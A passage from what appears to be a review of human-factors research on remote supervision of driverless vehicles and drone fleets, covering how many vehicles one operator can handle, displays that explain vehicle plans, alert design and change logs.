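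Weather and passing aircraft affect a whole area, and one response from the pilot can often cover every drone there, so doubling the number of drones needn't double the number of decisions. Adams concluded that performance and workload depended on how much communication the job required rather than on how many drones the pilot had. She had set out to test a similar hypothesis, that more drones or nests would do no harm. As with the result for nine cars in Coventry, the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than a significant difference would have been.

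The best-known result for a very large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In its field exercises, drones and ground robots carried out missions in a complex urban environment. A team led by Raytheon BBN, with Oregon State University and the company SIFT, built one of the swarms, which a single "swarm commander" directed from near the site. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) presents the first results on human performance in a real-world deployment of this kind.

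The commander of the swarm completed the missions, but Adams and colleagues' estimates of the commander's workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) understates this workload when it summarises the finding as one person supervising more than 100 robots without "an undue workload".

The result is important because the robots and the setting were real, but it comes from a single commander, so we can't tell from it how many other people could do the job. Commanding a swarm is also different from watching 100 vehicles. The team was called Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics, and "aggregate" is apt because the commander gives orders to groups of robots and software works out what each robot should do. The commander doesn't need to know why a particular robot has stopped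 if another can take its place.

Chris Lyman of the US Army told the m:N Working Group that the human role depends on whether a vehicle can be abandoned. A robotaxi company cannot abandon any of its cars. If one car in 100 stops with a passenger inside, someone has to find out what is wrong with it, even if the other 99 are driving normally.

### Too little to do

Participants at Coventry University made needless calls when supervising three cars, which suggests that the smallest fleet isn't always the safest, even though it keeps workload lowest. The university attributes the calls to a task that wasn't challenging enough and may have made people too alert.

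Another explanation is that participants with three cars saw more of each stop. Bogg and Birrell found a strong correlation (0.83) between the length of a stop and the chance that someone would intervene. A person with three cars notices a stop at once and has time to doubt it, while a person with nine may not look at the car until it is about to move off. If so, part of the improvement with a larger fleet comes from missing stops that would have caused a false alarm, and the same inattention could delay help for a car that needs it.

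The Coventry trials were too busy to test boredom, which is a different problem from impatience. Participants supervising three cars met a stop that might need help about once every three minutes. If each car sent one request every 20 hours, as in the example of an improved fleet, an operator with three cars would wait nearly seven hours between requests. The simulated missions in which operators' attention declined over several hours are much closer to that situation than a 15-minute trial is.

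The delivery pilots' results are some evidence that low workload doesn't always come with good awareness. When the pilots had to avoid two other aircraft at once, their overall workload was the lowest of any condition, yet their awareness also fell. They were looking at the relevant parts of the traffic display, so inattention doesn't obviously explain the drop. Perhaps they focused on the two aircraft and gave less attention to everything else the questions covered.

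A small fleet can also leave time for useful work. Xu and colleagues' inspection pilots intervened more with five drones than with 15, but much of this was planning, and each drone inspected more points than in the larger fleets. Whether spare time helps or harms seems to depend on what an operator can do with it. These pilots could use it to choose better routes, while the Coventry participants could only keep watching or, if they had a doubt, call for help.

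### Why the limits run from two to over 100

The experiments differ in so many ways that the number of vehicles may be the least informative thing about them.

| Experiment | What the person did | What the vehicles did alone | Problems to deal with | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry cars | Spotted cars in difficulty and passed them on | Drove and explained their stops | One per car every ten minutes | 24 drivers | Best with 5 to 7 |
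| Road-works requests | Guided cars that asked for help | Followed the guidance | Up to four requests at once | 23 people | Several requests manageable, within limits |
| Military drones | Kept four drones on schedule and changed their plans | Followed their plans | 7 or 13 new plans per half hour | 12 students and military personnel | Some people not in effective control of 4 |
| Inspection drones | Watched, rerouted and sometimes flew them | Inspected buildings | More position failures in larger fleets | 6 drone pilots | Awareness of faults fell between 5 and 10 |
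| Delivery drones | Avoided other aircraft and handled weather | Flew their deliveries | One or two aircraft to avoid, or weather | Pilots in command | No major change from 10 to 24 nests |
| OFFSET swarm | Gave orders to a swarm | Worked out each robot's part | Whatever the mission produced | One commander | Over 100, with frequent overload |

The military drones and the Coventry cars needed attention about equally often. The busier sessions with four drones required 13 new plans in half an hour, or one per drone every nine minutes, while each Coventry car needed attention every ten minutes. Yet Cummings and Mitchell judged that some of their participants were not effectively controlling four drones, while the Coventry participants did best with five to seven cars. An obvious reason for the difference is that the drone operators had to work out each solution themselves, which took 82 seconds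 on average, though the two simulations also differed in other ways.

Participants in the Coventry simulation handed problems over to a colleague. If they had instead spent one minute helping the car on each call, at one call per car every ten minutes, each car would have taken up 10% of their time. Seven cars would have reached the 70% guideline for utilisation, and nine would have left only 10% of the time for watching. A control room that copies the Coventry ratio therefore also needs a colleague to take over problems.

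NASA Langley has adopted a similar principle for its own flights. Politowicz explained to the m:N Working Group that an operator should hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to someone else who can concentrate on it. The ratio then has to count that second person. If four people monitor seven cars each and two more help, the ratio is 28 cars to six people, or fewer than five cars per person.

In their comparison of ways to guide vehicles through road works, Colley and Rukzio (2025) gave people up to four requests at once. All four cars needed help, so this number can't be compared with the seven cars under observation in Coventry without a figure for how often cars need help. In the earlier example of a queue, in which each car needs one minute of help every 30 minutes, a fleet of 120 cars would produce an average of four open requests.

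Researchers also use different standards to set a limit on vehicles per operator. The Coventry results could support a limit of five (best awareness), seven (the top of the best range for monitoring) or nine (no significant loss). The inspection results could support five drones if the standard is knowing which ones have stopped, or 15 if it is the number of points inspected. The OFFSET commander succeeded by the standard of completing the missions, despite an overload that another study might have counted as failure. Rorie and colleagues add that the number of aircraft one person can support depends on how much the automation helps and how demanding the task is.

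Companies are planning to give each operator more vehicles than the monitoring experiments have tested. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), report that some commercial models have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles, and argue that a gap is opening between what companies want and what is suitable for people. Whether the Coventry experiment counts against such a plan depends on what the company means by supervising. If the operator has to notice a stuck car on the screen, 30 cars is more than three times the experiment's largest fleet of nine, for which the result was already doubtful. If the operator only responds to requests from the cars, the number of cars matters much less than how often they send requests, how long each request takes to answer, and whether the cars send them when they should.

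## Experiments on displays that explain what a vehicle is doing

A message such as "Stopped In Congestion" gave the Coventry participants a reason for a stop, and most of them acted on it. A display can also show what the vehicle plans to do, the evidence behind the plan and what will probably happen next. Researchers use the term "transparency" for how much a display lets an operator see of a system's actions, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Much of the research uses simulated military vehicles to test whether people accept a computer's good plans and reject its bad ones.

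### Three levels of explanation

Many of these experiments are based on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what a display should show. Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds its reasons and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its predictions, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

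Suppose a driverless delivery van has stopped behind a parked lorry, with groceries due at 14:30. The operator might see this:

| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Stopped at 14:12. Delivering to Mill Lane by 14:30. Requests permission to pass the lorry on the right. |
| 2. Reasons | The lorry has stood for 90 seconds with its hazard lights on. Passing it means crossing a solid line. The only detour is closed. |
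| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | Arrival at 14:20 if the van passes, probably after 14:40 if it waits. No view of oncoming traffic beyond 40 metres. |

With level 1 alone, the operator knows what action the van needs permission for but must judge from the video whether it is sensible. Level 2 provides information the operator can check, such as whether the hazard lights are on. Level 3 contains the best reason to hesitate, because an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in about three seconds.

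An explanation can be useful even when it is wrong. If the van's software had mistaken the lorry for the end of a queue, level 2 might read "one vehicle ahead, queue expected to move". An operator who could see on the camera that the lorry's cab was empty would spot the mistake. The word "waiting" alone would not reveal it.

Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. In a 2017 review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara pointed out that this suggestion was still untested.

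### Calibrated reliance

Chen and colleagues expect a better explanation to lower people's trust in a system if it reveals that the system is unreliable. They aim for calibrated reliance, in which operators accept the system's correct plans and reject its wrong ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **The plan is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

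Researchers need to report both how often operators approve wrong plans and how often they reject right ones, as with missed and unnecessary interventions. If nine plans in ten are right, an operator who approves every plan without reading it is correct 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues add that an operator may reject a wrong plan and replace it with a different wrong plan. This can't happen in experiments where people choose between two plans and one is always right, but it can happen in remote assistance if the operator has to draw a new route.

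Two statistics from signal detection theory separate an operator's ability to tell right plans from wrong ones from their general readiness to agree. Let *H* be the share of right plans the operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong plans the operator accepts. Then

sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2,

where z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An operator who accepts 84% of right plans and 16% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0. Another who accepts 93% and 31% also has a sensitivity of 2, but a bias of −0.5. The second operator is no better at judging plans and simply agrees more often.

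### Mercado, Stowers and the IMPACT project

One of Chen and colleagues' examples was IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a project on software that helps one person plan missions for several unmanned vehicles. "UxV" stands for unmanned vehicles of any kind.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested explanations on a task of this kind. For each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, plan A was wrong because the software lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Participants received this information separately, so they could catch the error.

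The basic display showed only the plan. The next one added the reasons for it, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed uncertainty. It made wedges and vehicle icons partly transparent and added sentences about unknowns, such as the effect of fog on speed.

According to Bhaskara, participants accepted 87% of the right plans when they saw reasons, 11 percentage points more than with the basic display. Showing uncertainty as well raised this only to 89%, but it made a larger difference to wrong plans. Participants rejected 67% of those when they saw reasons, 12 points more than with the basic display, and 81% when they also saw uncertainty. Neither response time nor workload changed reliably.

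These rates correspond to about 5.5 correct decisions out of eight with the basic display, 6.4 with reasons and 6.9 with uncertainty. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored five, so people using the basic display did hardly better than that. The experiment is the strongest evidence for showing uncertainty, although each person saw only three wrong plans per display.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and colleagues developed and tested an interface that added predictions and uncertainty information. It showed how each plan was likely to perform in terms of time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. It also stated an unknown and the software's assumption about it, for instance that a search would be quick. Participants performed better when uncertainty was shown, but found the interface less usable. Bhaskara notes that participants accepted the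 largest number of correct plans with the fullest display, but that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a base-defence task with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles to study performance, response time, workload and trust. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, list this study among experiments in which fuller explanations improved decisions without adding time or workload. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also report that the benefits can come without a higher workload, and that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further.

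Better decisions don't prove that people understood the vehicles better. Only one of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed measured situation awareness, and it concerned a single robot that accompanied soldiers. In that study, Selkowitz and colleagues paused a simulation to ask participants about the robot's status, reasons and expected outcomes. Participants who saw the robot's predictions answered the questions about reasons and outcomes better than those who saw only its reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores did not differ reliably from those with simpler displays.

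### Larger experiments with less encouraging results

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, using advice from software that was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, along with conditions such as rain. One display showed how important each factor was. Another also showed the software's calculations as bar graphs, including the conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effects.

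The table compares this experiment with Mercado and colleagues' experiment, a convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, and the first of two experiments in Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Arrows run from the simplest display to the fullest.

| Experiment | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Response time | Workload |
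|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | 76% → 87% → 89% | 55% → 67% → 81% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Wright and colleagues | No reliable change | Better with reasons, but not with further detail | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 11.7 → 10.7 seconds | 4.5 → 4.2 out of 10 |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025 | 88% → 92% | No reliable change | No reliable change | Not compared |

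In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display led to about four more correct decisions per 100 missions, almost all of them acceptances of right plans. Participants got better at telling right plans from wrong ones (sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but they also became more willing to agree (bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39). For wrong plans, the two changes cancelled out, so participants rejected about as many as before.

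The first 2025 experiment gave 73 students advice that was right 80% of the time. The fuller display made them agree with the advice more often but did not improve their sensitivity. Overall accuracy did not improve in this experiment or in the follow-up with 88 students. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with their earlier ones, they found that fuller explanations improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. The average benefit therefore seems real, but it may come mostly from people accepting good advice more often.

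Other recent results are weaker still. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people received advice on whether to manoeuvre or stay on course. They followed correct advice to manoeuvre 76.2% of the time with a transparent display and 74.5% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The contrast with Mercado and colleagues, whose software was wrong in three missions out of eight, may be partly due to differences in how often the software was wrong. The 2024 paper cites an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which people knew the software's reliability in advance. A fuller explanation helped them reject wrong advice from less reliable software, but did not stop them from relying too much on more reliable software. Perhaps people check reasons more carefully when they expect errors.

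A driverless fleet's plans should be right far more often than those in any of these experiments. Suppose 990 of 1,000 plans are right, and operators accept 91% of right plans and reject 73% of wrong ones, as in the 2024 experiment. They would reject 89 right plans, which would only cause delays, and accept about three wrong ones, which could put a vehicle in danger. If operators accepted plans more readily because errors were so rare, they would cause fewer delays but accept more wrong plans.

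### Whether explanations slow people down

Displays with more information took longer to read in only some of the experiments. Participants in the 2024 study decided a second faster with the fuller display. The bar graphs gave them more to read, but the software had already done calculations that they would otherwise have done in their heads. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also describes evidence that transparency helped operators start evasive manoeuvres for drones sooner.

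Graf found the opposite with people preparing to drive a road vehicle remotely. He showed 18 people scenes in which an automated car had met an obstacle or a closed road. They touched a takeover button once they felt they understood the scene, then answered situation-awareness questions. The simpler display showed the camera images. The fuller one marked the obstacle, predicted other road users' paths, and added a map and an image from the car's laser scanner.

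With the fuller display, awareness rose from 31% to 51%, but the time before takeover rose from 17 to 35 seconds. Workload did not change reliably. People who took longer tended to know more, and Graf estimated that an average operator would need up to 50 seconds to reach 60% awareness. Participants found the marked obstacle and the predicted paths helpful, but considered the map too prominent and not useful for the task. They may therefore have spent some of the extra 18 seconds on information they didn't need.

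An explanation probably saves operators time when it gives them information they would otherwise have to work out, and slows them down when it gives them more to inspect. The off-road trials are consistent with this, since operators caught up much sooner when the vehicle could report that its plan had failed. Training also matters, and Tatasciore and colleagues' students practised and then made 100 decisions with each display, while Graf's participants saw only four scenes.

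### Convincing reasons for a wrong plan

Explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong plan. The increase in agreement in both papers by Tatasciore and colleagues is evidence for this, and they cite a later experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanations made people reject fewer wrong plans. Mercado and colleagues' participants rejected more wrong plans, so explanations don't always lead to over-reliance. The review in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* finds that transparency usually improves decisions, but some experiments show no benefit or a bias towards agreeing.

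Showing how confident the software is does not solve the problem. Half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 60% or 90% confident. This made no difference to their overall accuracy. They rejected 74% of wrong plans when the software was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. The confidence levels were accurate on average, so it was reasonable to agree more often with highly confident advice, but the errors in that advice were harder to catch.

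Adding detail to an explanation can also cancel its benefit. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, software recommended route changes. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog, but this improvement disappeared when it also showed how long ago the report had arrived. Bhaskara suggests that too much information can encourage complacency. Alternatively, participants may not have known how to interpret an hour-old fog report, and so accepted the recommendation.

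Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the supporting information from the recommendation. They expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation to follow. Participants seemed to study the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. This weakens the argument that operators would judge better if the vehicle gave them facts without a recommendation.

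The displays in these military experiments gave reasons mostly as icons, graphs and short statements. A language model could turn the van's sensor data into a fluent paragraph, which might be easier to follow but also more persuasive. A test of such explanations would have to include wrong plans and count how often operators accepted them. Ratings of trust or helpfulness would not be enough, because participants in the 2024 experiment trusted the software more when they had the fuller display, even though the software was no more reliable.

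### What the system has not detected

If the van proposes to pass the lorry and the display lists only the lorry and the solid line as reasons, the display looks complete even when the software has failed to detect a cyclist.

The 2024 experiment contained errors of this kind. When the software overlooked a condition such as rain, the symbol for it was missing from the bar graph, but the map and a list of alerts still showed it, so participants could find the error by comparing the displays. In other cases, the software noticed a condition but miscalculated its effect. Across all the errors, the fuller explanation hardly improved participants' ability to reject wrong plans. People may find a missing symbol hard to notice, as the airline pilots did when the landing signal vanished from their instruments. A remote operator has a harder task than the participants because nobody supplies a complete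 list of what is in the street.

A second program can check for signs that the vehicle's software has misread the scene. Graf describes work by Fridman and colleagues, who ran a second driving system alongside Tesla's Autopilot and treated disagreement between the two as a warning. This method predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether a disengagement would occur five seconds later. Graf's own prototype reconstructs the camera image from the labels the software has given to each part of it. If the software mislabels traffic cones, the reconstruction won't match the original there, and the display marks the spot with a warning symbol.

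Graf tested the symbols on 15 people at a simulated junction where road works blocked the car's path. After seven seconds, people shown the symbols answered 40% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 10% for those without them. After ten seconds, the group with symbols scored 80%, again higher than the group without. But each average comes from only four or five scores, and everyone saw the same junction, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The idea is still promising because the warning doesn't depend on the driving software detecting its own mistake. The warning would not help if both programs missed the same object, or if a camera could not see it.

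The operator therefore still needs the video as well as the summary, because the video offers the best chance of finding an object that the summary omits.

### One vehicle among many

Although the military experiments involved several vehicles, participants usually made one decision at a time. They read a single explanation comparing two plans, then moved on to the next mission. An operator who monitors 20 cars could have 20 explanations to read while the cars keep moving.

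Reading time therefore matters more when an operator supervises many cars, and avoiding a long explanation helps more than saving a second on a short one. In the earlier example with a fan-out of 11, a display that lengthened each interaction by the 18 seconds Graf measured would reduce fan-out to about nine. A display that saved one second, as in the 2024 experiment, would barely change it.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, studied people working with several automated agents of two types, an assistant that helps people assign unmanned vehicles and a partly autonomous system that keeps a vessel in position. The road-works study, *Introducing ROADS*, compared path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint setting as ways of instructing several vehicles. Its results are about how operators reply to a vehicle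 and don't show how much explanation an operator can read before replying.

One solution is to show level 1 for every vehicle, and the reasons and predictions only on request. In 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants who had this option opened the fuller explanation on 41% of missions, more often on those they had rated as difficult. But 12 of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never opened it, even though they would not have had to wait for it. Having the choice did not improve decisions compared with a fixed display, and it raised workload in the first experiment.

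Explanations also go out of date while the operator is looking elsewhere, as "waiting" did for car A in the three-car example. A paragraph of reasons would go out of date too, and the operator might find it more convincing. The display could update the explanation and mark what has changed since the operator last read it, although Wright and colleagues' result suggests that a time stamp alone may confuse people.

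Alerts, timers and status colours can help an operator choose which explanation to open. Without them, the operator has to rely on suspicion. But if a car has mistaken a parked lorry for a queue of traffic, its status looks ordinary, so the operator has little reason to open the explanation that would reveal the mistake.

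## Experiments on displays that direct attention across a fleet

When a car's software misidentifies a parked lorry as a queue, the operator has no reason to open the car's explanation. But the car stands still for longer than it would in a moving queue, and a timer or a change of colour can draw attention to that. This is harder to do for a whole fleet. If every stationary car gets a bright border, the operator may have ten to look at. Highlighting only one car means the operator will look less at the others, including any that the software wrongly classifies as healthy.

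The problem is hardest in remote monitoring. In remote assistance, the display only has to help agents decide which request to answer first.

### Timers and status colours

In the Coventry simulation, a car's border was green while the car was driving and turned amber once the car had stood for ten seconds. Red meant that the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again. Bogg and Birrell added the amber stage to help participants find stuck cars. To test it, they left it out once in each trial, so that one car's border stayed green during its last stop, which lasted much longer than ten seconds. Each participant had four of these stops. Two were meant to prompt a call for help, and the other two were ordinary stops that needed none.

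Without the amber border, participants called for help more often, both at the stops meant to prompt a call (p = 0.004) and at ordinary stops (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more stuck cars. Stop length doesn't explain the increase at ordinary stops, because the researchers compared only stops of similar length.

They attribute the result to two psychological tendencies. People keep thinking about unfinished events (the Zeigarnik effect) and prefer acting to waiting (action bias). Operators therefore feel pressure to intervene when a car is stationary, and the amber border relieves that pressure by making the car seem aware of its situation.

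The amber border probably did reassure people, but the calls for help have a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was likely to be temporary and green meant the car was not stopped. A green border on a car that had been standing for 40 seconds contradicted both the video and the timer, so it looked like a fault, and calling for help was sensible. The missing alert also always came at the car's last stop in the trial, when participants may have been less patient. A better test would vary when the alert is missing and compare amber with both a neutral border and an incorrect green one.

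The alert also reduced the calls that the researchers wanted participants to make. In signal detection theory, this looks like a change in bias. Participants became more reluctant to call, and there is no sign that they got better at telling a stuck car from a waiting one. Bogg and Birrell accept that the alert could do harm in a genuine failure, but still recommend that a car confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is unsure. That seems risky, because an operator can't tell whether a silent car is unsure, has lost its connection or has not noticed a problem. An explicit warning of uncertainty, like the red border, avoids this ambiguity.

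The colours also mattered less than the cars' text messages, which participants nearly always followed. The strong correlation between stop length and the chance of a call may come partly from the trial design, since the stops meant to prompt a call were much longer on average. Many participants said afterwards that they valued the timer.

A plain timer doesn't show whether a stop is unusually long. In the simulation, ordinary stops lasted 45 seconds on average for passengers, 22 seconds for congestion and 12 seconds for pedestrians on the road. A timer that compared each stop with the usual length for its type might prevent some needless calls during boarding. It might also draw attention to the car behind the lorry, because the car would report congestion and its stop would soon exceed the usual 22 seconds. Bogg and Birrell did not test such a timer.

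### Why most alerts are false

About 68% of the stops in the simulation were designed to turn the border amber, so the alert could do little to pick out the few cars that needed help. Even if the border had turned amber at every stop that needed help, a car with an amber border would have been at most 1.5 times as likely to need help as the average stopped car (1 ÷ 0.68).

A more selective alert may still be wrong most of the time, because so few stops need help. Let *b* be the share of stops that need help (the base rate), *h* the share of those that set off the alert, and *f* the share of ordinary stops that set it off by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is

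*hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 stops an hour and ten of them need help. The alert detects 90% of those ten (*h* = 90%) and goes off by mistake at 5% of the other stops (*f* = 5%). The table shows the results for one hour, and how they change with a stricter alert (*h* = 70%, *f* = 1%) or with better cars, where only one stop an hour needs help.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Missed cars | Share of alerts that are real |
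|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alert | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% |
| Stricter alert | 7 | 10 | 3 | 41% |
| Original alert, better cars | 0.9 | 50 | 0.1 | 2% |

With the original alert, an operator who spends ten seconds checking each false alarm loses more than eight minutes an hour. An operator who finds nothing wrong 50 times an hour may also learn to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The stricter alert avoids 40 false alarms an hour but misses two more cars, so it is a reasonable choice only if somebody else, such as a passenger, is likely to report those cars.

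Better driving software makes each alert less likely to signal a real problem. Operators have almost as many alerts to check as before, but only about one in 57 is real. A company that improves its driving software therefore also has to make its alerts more selective, or its operators will learn to ignore them.

The calculation treats misses as random, but some are predictable. If the alert depends on the same software that mistook the lorry for a queue, the alert will miss the car every time that error occurs. A timer gives many false alarms, but it will catch this error because it only needs to detect that the car is not moving.

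### Ranking vehicles and requests

A computer can also work out which vehicle the operator should attend to next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this with simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. The operator had eight minutes and could help only one robot at a time. The operator gained a point for each object collected and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end.

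In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 16 people supervised two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six. People with eight robots could have left some unused, but only three did. The others tended to send too many into the building and then could not get them all out in time. The poor results with eight robots were therefore partly due to how people divided their attention, which a computer might be able to improve.

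Crandall and colleagues used data from that experiment to simulate how the robots' situations changed with and without the operator's attention. They searched for the best order of priority for each minute of the mission. For instance, the resulting priorities ranked sending robots into the building low during the last three minutes. The model predicted that operators with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed these priorities.

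Twelve other people then supervised eight robots in three ways. They chose the next robot themselves, chose with the computer's suggestions highlighted in orange, or clicked a "Next" button to get the robot the computer had selected. Scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the computer selected. The predicted improvement did not appear, but twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference.

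Automatic selection lowered people's ratings of their workload, but each interaction took 1.6 seconds longer than when they chose for themselves. This was partly because they sometimes needed more time to understand the situation of a robot they had not selected, a delay Olsen and Goodrich had warned about. Eight of the 12 participants liked automatic selection least, and eight liked the highlighted suggestions best. Most did not consider the suggestions ideal or important, and their choices matched the computer's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% when they had no suggestions. Several still said that a highlight had drawn their attention to a robot they might have overlooked.

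A small change in equipment was also enough to make the model's original predictions wrong. Between the two experiments, the researchers had upgraded a computer, and its more sensitive mouse wheel shortened one of the operator's tasks from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. The argument is at least as strong for a driverless fleet, where a software update or heavy rain could change how long each car can be left alone.

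In remote assistance, a wrong ranking makes an urgent request wait behind less important ones. Suppose one agent is busy 70% of the time, and requests arrive at random and take a minute on average, with random variation. The agent always finishes one request before starting another, and takes urgent ones first. If *u* is the share of the agent's time that goes to requests marked urgent, the standard formulas for a queue with two priorities give these average waits in minutes:

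urgent: 0.7 / (1 − *u*)

routine: 0.7 / [0.3 × (1 − *u*)].

| How the queue works | Urgent request, ranked correctly | Urgent request, ranked as routine |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 140 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 10% of requests marked urgent | 45 seconds | 151 seconds |
| 50% of requests marked urgent | 65 seconds | 215 seconds |

When the software marks one request in ten as urgent, an urgent request that it wrongly ranks as routine waits more than three times as long as it would if ranked correctly. It waits only 11 seconds longer than it would without any ranking, so the ranking is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. A misranked request waits much longer when the software marks half of all requests as urgent, because many more requests are ahead of it. One safeguard is to raise a request's rank as it waits.

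The formulas also assume that an agent eventually answers every request. A monitoring operator may never look at a car near the bottom of a ranked list, so wrongly placing a car there can do much more harm than a delay of a minute or two.

### Maps and logs of changes

A map can keep every vehicle in view and show details only for the one the operator selects. Conventional map displays do this on a flat screen, and FleetScape did it with miniature drones above a model city. But an ordinary map shows only the vehicles' current state, so the operator has to remember whether a stationary dot was moving a minute ago.

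People are bad at spotting important changes among many aircraft, and they overestimate their ability. In an experiment from *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005), people watched 13 or 40 aircraft on a map and reported the most threatening changes, such as a turn or an increase in speed. With only the map and the usual tools, they correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task.

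People did better when a table beside the map listed each change and its time. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further. Smallman and St. John had expected the circles to clutter the map, and every circle looked the same whatever had changed. The best display, which they called CHEX (for "Change History Explicit"), highlighted an aircraft on the map when people selected its entry in the table, and let them sort the entries by aircraft or type of change. With 40 aircraft, people identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the basic display, and 40% faster than with the circles.

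A display can also fade the less important vehicles. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes software that used simple rules to judge how threatening each aircraft was and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. Performance improved substantially. Fading keeps every vehicle on the map, but as with any other ranking, an operator will probably be slower to notice a problem with a low-ranked vehicle, such as a faded car that is stuck.

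The best evidence for the change log comes from St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. Thirty-five people, in five groups, monitored about 50 aircraft on a map. One group had no aid, and the other four each had a different one: the linked log, markers on aircraft that had changed, a button that replayed the last interruption at 20 times normal speed, or the replay with markers. In each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank five times, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft continued to move. The table shows how long people with three of the displays took to report a change they noticed, excluding the time the screen was blank.

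| Display | Change while the map was visible | Change during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Map with replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Map with linked log | 1 second | 10 seconds |

People with the log missed no changes. Those with markers missed few but made the most errors, because they often had to guess how the marked aircraft had changed. Similarly, a flashing dot might direct a remote operator to the right car, but a log entry such as "14:12, sensor fault" would also identify the problem.

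These results overstate the log's benefit for two reasons. The simulation listed every significant change, which software watching real traffic could not do, and participants only had to report changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes two experiments at Université Laval that show how much the lack of other tasks matters.

In the first experiment, 51 students defended a simulated ship. They had to classify aircraft, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive, fire missiles at them, and notice when a harmless aircraft became hostile. Students with a log missed 14.9% of these changes and those without one missed 13.2%, but the difference was not significant. However, students with the log were more likely to miss a change that they had looked at, rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3), and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship. They looked at the log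 only about 2% of the time.

In the second experiment, 39 other students only had to report the critical changes. This time the same log helped them miss fewer changes and respond faster, and it lowered their mental load. The log probably failed in the first experiment because participants were too busy to pay attention to it. Clutter alone can't explain the failure, because the log was equally cluttered in both experiments, with only eight critical changes among the 33 it recorded in each four-minute scenario.

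A change log therefore looks promising for an operator who only monitors a fleet and passes problems to a colleague, as the Coventry participants did, but it is riskier for someone who also solves the problems. The Laval researchers suggest sorting the entries by importance or putting the information on the main display, though they warn that automatic sorting will sometimes be wrong.

### Returning after an interruption

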